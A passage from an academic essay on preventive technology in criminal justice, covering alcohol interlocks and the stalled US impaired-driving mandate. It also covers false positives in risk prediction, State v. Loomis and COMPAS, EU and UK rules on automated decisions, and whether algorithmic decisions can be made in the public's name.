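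The count shows that interlocks often stop people who have been drinking, but not how many crashes they prevent. One driver may account for many blocked starts, and some drivers may have then borrowed another car. The count also gives little sign of moral learning, since these people knew the device was there and still tried to drive after drinking. However, some may have been using the interlock to check whether they were sober enough to drive. Rich predicted this kind of ambiguity when he wrote that innocent people would come to rely on preventive devices.

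Rich also writes that interlocks have proved effective in reducing reoffending. To judge whether they lead to moral learning, we need to know how drivers behave after the device is removed. The best test would randomly assign convicted drivers to an interlock or no interlock, and compare the two groups' offences after the devices were removed. If both groups then offended equally often, the interlock would have stopped drivers from offending without changing them. A lower rate in the interlock group would be harder to interpret, because those drivers might have come to care more about other people's safety or might have got used to taking taxis.

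Even a clear result would reveal little about a sensor in every car. A court has already condemned the drivers who have interlocks, so they have received the moral message as well as the device. Most people would encounter the sensor without a court ever having condemned them.

### The American requirement

In November 2021 the US Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to require impaired-driving technology in new passenger cars. The technology may measure blood alcohol, monitor how the person drives, or do both. It must work without any action by the driver and "prevent or limit" the car's operation if it detects impairment. Congress set a deadline of November 2024 for the final rule. In *Letter to NHTSA on HALT Act*, Dingell and Lujan (2025) complained that the deadline had passed without action.

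NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a February report to Congress, explains the delay. The regulator still intends to issue the rule, since crashes involving a driver over the limit killed 12,429 people in 2023, about 30 per cent of American road deaths. But it found no sensor in production that could passively measure whether a driver had reached the legal limit. Cameras that watch the driver mostly look for drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness. NHTSA must also write an objective test that manufacturers can be certain of passing, and has built a prototype machine that imitates a drunk person's breath. It also has to decide what a car should do if it detects impairment during a journey, since stopping in a traffic lane could be dangerous.

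NHTSA's greatest concern is accuracy. Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year, and NHTSA warns that a system that was right 99.9 per cent of the time could still make millions or tens of millions of mistakes. The figure would actually be higher, since one error in every thousand trips comes to 227 million. NHTSA also cites an estimate of 127 million drunk-driving episodes in 2020. If the sensor were equally accurate with drunk and sober drivers, nearly two out of three drivers it stopped would be sober. Real sensors would probably make fewer mistakes with people who had drunk nothing, but NHTSA knows of no technology whose makers claim anything close to 99.9 per cent accuracy.

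These errors matter on Beyleveld and Brownsword's own terms. A sober woman who cannot start her car to escape a violent partner has lost some of the protection the generic conditions are supposed to give her. Alcohol detection could satisfy all three reservations in principle, but requiring it now would be unjust because the available devices cannot distinguish drunk drivers from sober ones well enough.

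American opponents call the technology a "kill switch", although the definition Congress adopted describes a system in the car and gives no one remote control of it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives rejected an attempt to block its funding, according to Dallas Express' *Ready for your next car to decide if you're too impaired*. By July, Representative Scott Perry was promoting a bill to repeal the requirement on grounds of privacy and cost, McGreevy (2026) reported in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'* The same summer, social media rumours about the 2027 model year prompted Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn't Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027*. On 24 October, Fix (2026) wrote in *Kill-Switch Update* that NHTSA had still not formally proposed a rule.

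Cars with technology that addresses impaired driving may reach buyers even if the law does not require it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose ratings influence car makers, plans to include such features in the criteria for its top award by 2030, and NHTSA is considering adding them to its consumer information. People who bought one of these cars would be choosing to limit their own options, so most of the objection from liberty would not apply. But the drivers most determined to drink and drive would probably buy a car without the technology.

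## Who may judge that a person is dangerous: an official, a company or a machine?

### The error that nobody sees

Bridge barriers and locking wheels treat everyone alike. A state that wants to restrict only future offenders must first decide who they are, and it can make two kinds of mistake. It can leave alone someone who goes on to commit a crime, or it can restrict someone who would have done no harm (a false positive). Brownsword and Harel expect officials to worry more about the first mistake because of the psychology of regret. A judge who releases a man regrets it if he then robs someone, but if she detains a man who would have stayed out of trouble, she never finds out that she was wrong.

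They also quote the legal scholar Andrea Roth, who wrote in 2016 that people who promote machines in criminal justice for their accuracy typically want one type of accuracy, namely fewer guilty people going free.

An invented example shows how large the hidden mistake can be. Suppose 100 people in a population of 10,000 would commit a serious crime, and a prediction tool flags 80 of them and 10 per cent of the other 9,900.

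| | Would offend | Would not offend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The tool finds four out of five future offenders and clears nine out of ten harmless people. About 93 per cent of the people it flags are still false positives, because harmless people far outnumber offenders. Alcohol sensors in cars have the same problem. If half of 10,000 people would offend, the same tool would flag 4,000 offenders and 500 others, so only one flagged person in nine would be a false positive. Prediction therefore works worst for rare crimes, including many of those people fear most.

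If the state restricts all 1,070 people, the public will hear about the 20 offenders whom the tool missed. The 990 people it wrongly flagged will commit no crimes, and officials may credit the restrictions for that. Any pressure to change the tool will probably be to flag more people.

### Considering a score and relying on it

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided whether a judge may use a risk score when sentencing. Eric Loomis denied taking part in a drive-by shooting but pleaded guilty to less serious charges. His pre-sentence report included a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that uses more than 100 factors, including age, gender and criminal history, to rate defendants from 1 to 10. COMPAS rated him at high risk of reoffending, and the judge cited this among other reasons for refusing probation. Loomis argued that this violated his constitutional right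 to a fair procedure, known as due process, because COMPAS took gender into account and because its owner kept its workings secret, so he could not challenge its science.

The court ruled against him but limited how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may consider it when deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, but it may not be the determining factor, and they must explain what else supports the sentence. The report must also carry written warnings that the program's weighting of factors is secret, that its scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. Other required warnings are that nobody had yet completed a study checking the program against Wisconsin's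 population and that its developers did not design it for sentencing.

The Chief Justice added that a court may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. That distinction is hard to maintain, because a score is useful only if it can change a decision, and in a close case that means determining the result. The duty to explain other factors helps, because an appeal court can examine them, but a judge can also find them after she has used the score to decide.

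Chiao would compare the program with actual judges. People expect sentencing to be accurate, impartial, consistent and intelligible, and he thinks human judges do poorly by those standards. It would "be a disappointment", he writes, if risk algorithms were merely no worse. He notes that people take medicines and board aircraft without being able to explain how they work. He is more concerned about private companies developing the software without regulation.

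*Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a chapter replying to Chiao's comparative argument, accepts that small improvements are worth having but objects that nobody can recognise an improvement without an ideal to measure it against. Suppose human judges in the invented example had missed 40 offenders and restricted 300 harmless people. The tool would stop 20 more crimes but restrict 690 more harmless people, or about 35 for each extra crime stopped. The comparison alone cannot show whether that is an improvement, because the answer depends on how many harmless people a community is willing to restrict to prevent one crime.

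Brownsword and Harel accept much of what Chiao says about explanation. They suggest that people may not need to know how an algorithm works, provided that it can give reasons they accept as a reasonable justification. If it cannot, they say, being subject to it would be like living under brilliant rulers from another planet who cannot communicate with us. Requiring acceptable reasons is a better test than requiring disclosure of the mechanism. Full disclosure might show that a man's score is high because he is nineteen and lives in a certain postcode, which explains the score but does not justify restricting him.

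Since 2019 the test has become easier to pass superficially, because language models can write plausible reasons for almost any decision. The decision should therefore depend on the reasons given, so that if the defendant disproves one, the result can change. Human judges sometimes fail this test too, but an appeal court can hold them to the reasons they gave.

### Proof that someone would have offended

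Beyleveld and Brownsword use Gewirth's theory to set limits on measures aimed at particular people. They propose three principles:

1. The state should act only on evidence that shows, beyond all reasonable doubt, that the person would otherwise have committed a crime that threatens the generic conditions of agency.
2. The restriction should be no more than is necessary and proportionate to protect those conditions.
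3. The person should have the right to make the state explain its reasons for believing that she would have offended, and to challenge the necessity and proportionality of the restriction.

Brownsword and Harel apply the same standard of proof when the state restricts a whole class of people, because false positives are most likely in those cases.

The tool in the invented example falls far short of the first principle, because a flagged person has only about a 7 per cent chance of being a future offender. The law does not define proof beyond reasonable doubt as a percentage, but if it required being right at least 95 times in 100, a tool that found 80 offenders could flag no more than four of the 9,900 harmless people, or about one in 2,500. The tool in the example flags one in ten. Beyleveld and Brownsword admit that algorithms might not yet meet their standard, and conclude that the technology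 should be changed to fit the principles.

Governments can try to avoid such a high standard by saying that prevention is not punishment. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the US Supreme Court treated the detention of dangerous defendants before trial as regulation. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, imagined Congress finding that unemployed people committed much of the country's violent crime and that much violent crime happened at night. He argued that the majority's reasoning would let Congress impose a night-time curfew on everyone without a job and call it regulation. Beyleveld and Brownsword add that a state makes an adverse moral judgment about a person when it restricts her as a likely criminal, but not when it isolates an innocent carrier of a disease.

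A deeper objection is that nobody can ever check such a judgment. When a court convicts John Doe of a robbery, there is a fact about whether he did it, but when the state acts to prevent Richard Roe from committing one, there may be no fact about what he would have done, and nobody could observe it if there were. Beyleveld and Brownsword reply that courts have no direct access to the facts either. In both cases officials form beliefs from evidence and can revise them when new evidence appears.

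This reply shows that we can meaningfully call Roe a false positive, but a mistake about him is still harder to correct than one about Doe. DNA or another man's confession may clear Doe years later, whereas new evidence can at most weaken the case against Roe. Researchers can measure how often a tool is wrong only by leaving some flagged people unrestricted and seeing what they do, so the state loses the evidence of false positives once it restricts everyone the tool flags.

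The first principle can also be too demanding. Suppose that, on the best evidence, a woman's former partner has a 60 per cent chance of trying to kill her. Under the principle, the state could prosecute him for any threats he had made and offer her protection, but it could not restrict him merely because he would probably attack. Gewirth's theory also gives her a right to help, so the theory does not obviously require near-certainty when her life is at stake. The principle is more convincing for tools that scan thousands of people who have done nothing to attract attention. It also gives the state a reason to prefer measures such as bridge barriers, which do not require anyone to identify the attacker.

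### The human who can overrule the machine

European data protection law offers another safeguard. The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 forbids decisions that seriously affect a person and are based "solely" on automated processing, unless a law authorises them and gives the person at least the right to have a human intervene. Drawing on Lynskey's article, Brownsword and Harel ask how much an official must do before a decision stops being solely automated. If token approval is enough, police forces can easily avoid the rule.

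They also doubt that intervention would change many decisions. Making a complaint is expensive and complicated, so they expect mainly wealthy and sophisticated people to do it. Officials may also defer to the machine. Brownsword and Harel quote the legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu, who warned in 2018 that human overseers could become "mere button-pushers".

In the invented example, an official who corrected every false positive would have to overrule the tool in 990 of 1,070 cases. Each time, she would risk releasing one of the 80 real offenders and taking the blame, so fear of regret would make her even more likely to defer to the tool. Deferring is not always a mistake, since an official with only the same data may be worse than the tool at telling real offenders from false positives. She is useful if she can find out something new, for example by interviewing the person or checking whether a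 record is accurate.

Brownsword and Harel expect that regulators, rather than individual complainants, will have to control smart machines by licensing them before use and auditing their performance afterwards. An audit can reveal a pattern that no complainant could see, such as a high rate of false positives in one ethnic group. But it does not free a person who is wrongly restricted today, so she still needs the right to an explanation and the right to challenge the restriction.

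*Israeli Supreme Court Imposes Duties on Organizations Using AI* (law.co.il, 2026) reports a ruling that gives another reason not to depend on complaints. The court noted that a citizen is unlikely to discover that a decision about her rests on a machine's error. It allowed a public authority to use AI but required the authority to oversee the AI and verify its output.

### The law since 2019

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, goes further than a right to human intervention. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling a person or assessing her personality to predict whether she will commit a crime. The Act's preamble says that the law should judge people on their actual behaviour, and that characteristics such as nationality, place of residence, debts or type of car cannot justify such a prediction on their own. The ban does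 not cover systems that help a human assess someone's involvement in a crime when objective, verifiable facts already link her to it.

This protects Roe if the police have nothing but a profile of him. However, like the earlier directive, it depends on the word "solely", and it regulates the kind of evidence without setting a standard of proof. A tool that also used his past convictions might be lawful even if most of the people it flagged were false positives. The Act classifies many of the systems it still allows as high-risk, which will bring duties such as human oversight and record-keeping, but no requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt. *The use of algorithmic systems by public administrations* notes that public bodies still use most of their algorithms to inform decisions, so rules about fully automated decisions miss much of what these bodies do.

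Britain is outside the Act and has loosened its own rules. When Brownsword and Harel wrote, the Data Protection Act 2018 allowed the police to take significant decisions by machine alone only if a law required or authorised it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now generally permits such decisions, but keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive data, such as data about race or health. The police must normally tell the person about the decision and let her contest it and obtain human intervention. They may withhold these safeguards where necessary to avoid prejudicing the prevention of crime, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The new law treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful" human involvement. In principle, this means token approval doesn't count, but it will be hard to decide whether a reviewer who always agrees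 with the machine is meaningfully involved.

In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch published documents about a study by Britain's Ministry of Justice, originally called the "homicide prediction project". The study used police and government data to look for ways of identifying people at risk of committing murder. The ministry said it was only research. Even among people with convictions, murder is much rarer than the crime in the invented example, so if a tool had the same error rates, an even larger share of the people it flagged would be false positives.

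In August 2025 the government announced plans for a map, to be ready by 2030, that would predict where crime was likely. Because the map would cover streets rather than people, it falls outside Beyleveld and Brownsword's principles until the police use it to restrict someone. In January 2026 Andy Marsh, the head of the College of Policing, spoke of using predictive analytics to stop dangerous men before they attacked women. That would require judgments about individuals, so the second and third principles would matter as much as the first, though a visit from an officer would need much less justification than a curfew.

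### In whose name?

Accuracy alone does not entitle an official, a company or a machine to judge that a person is dangerous. Joh's smart cities would depend on software that private companies own and keep secret, and social media companies already police what people post. Brownsword and Harel cautiously suggest that public officials should make decisions about criminal law in the name of the public as a whole. Otherwise some people's liberty depends on the will of another private person, even if that person serves the public well.

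The argument comes from *The Case Against Privatization*, in which Dorfman and Harel maintain that a private company can do what the state orders, but its action does not count as the state's own. Punishment is meant to express public condemnation, which a private prison cannot do, however well it treats prisoners. In *Against Privatization as Such* (2015), they add that privatisation of any kind cuts citizens off from decisions and weakens their sense of shared responsibility.

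*Reclaiming the Public*, a 2024 book that Harel co-wrote, sets out the fuller theory. The legal scholar Alexander Volokh explains and criticises it in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?* (2026). As he describes the theory, an official acts in the public's name only if she defers to the public's point of view and not her own. To do this, she must belong to a community of officials who work out together what the public interest requires, and that community must be open to guidance from politicians.

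Volokh notes that Dorfman and Harel's main examples are punishment and war, which leaves it unclear whether crime prevention must also be public. Shopkeepers may detain suspected thieves, and landowners may keep out trespassers. Beyleveld and Brownsword's argument about moral judgment suggests distinguishing measures that judge a person from those that don't. A shop that fits locking wheels to its trolleys judges nobody, but restricting a man as a future criminal condemns him to some degree, so Dorfman and Harel have a stronger case for reserving the decision to restrict him to officials.

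Volokh mainly replies that a government can write public control into a contract. It could reserve the right to intervene in a company's decisions and to cancel the contract without penalty. Dorfman and Harel dismiss the idea of a company that fully defers to the state as "fantastic", but Volokh thinks companies will agree to almost anything for the right price. Wisconsin could, for example, refuse to buy any risk program whose workings defendants cannot examine. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) also treats the law as able to give a decision public status. It argues that private firms that make decisions about jobs, housing or credit should count as the public's agents for certain purposes, because the law already gives them duties to the public.

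A state could also avoid the problem of private ownership by writing its own software. That would not satisfy Dorfman and Harel (2024), who argue in *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?* that a decision by an AI algorithm cannot count as public. For a decision to be made in our name, they say, it must be transparent and open to participation and challenge. They think algorithms often fail these conditions for structural reasons, not because of a temporary defect. This goes beyond anything Harel and Brownsword said in 2019.

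The argument is persuasive for systems whose workings nobody can follow, but less so for simpler ones. A legislature could debate and publish a table that gave defendants one point for each previous conviction, and any defendant could check her score. Juries are also a difficulty for the argument. Volokh points out that jurors apply their own views, belong to no lasting community of practice and must not take guidance from politicians, yet they decide whether people are guilty. If a jury's verdict can be public, failing to meet the same conditions cannot be enough to disqualify a machine. Dorfman and Harel could answer that jurors, unlike machines, are members of the public.

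Their defence of independent agencies creates a further problem. They accept that an agency can be public without day-to-day political control because, unlike a private contractor, it has no right of its own to resist the state. A state-owned machine has no such right either, and the state can switch it off.

Other writers treat the lack of public authority as a problem that governments can fix. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) agrees that accuracy is not enough, but proposes adding reasons, participation and review to automated decisions. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes that the public help write the principles that govern AI systems and that special courts develop them. Frost (2024), in *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, asks how far machine learning compromises the public character of a decision, a question that allows for differences of degree.

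These proposals could let citizens write the general rules, but someone still has to answer for applying them to a particular person. In *Loomis*, a judge answered for the sentence, and an appeal court reviewed his reasons. Neither Loomis nor the judge could find out how the company had weighed the factors in the score.
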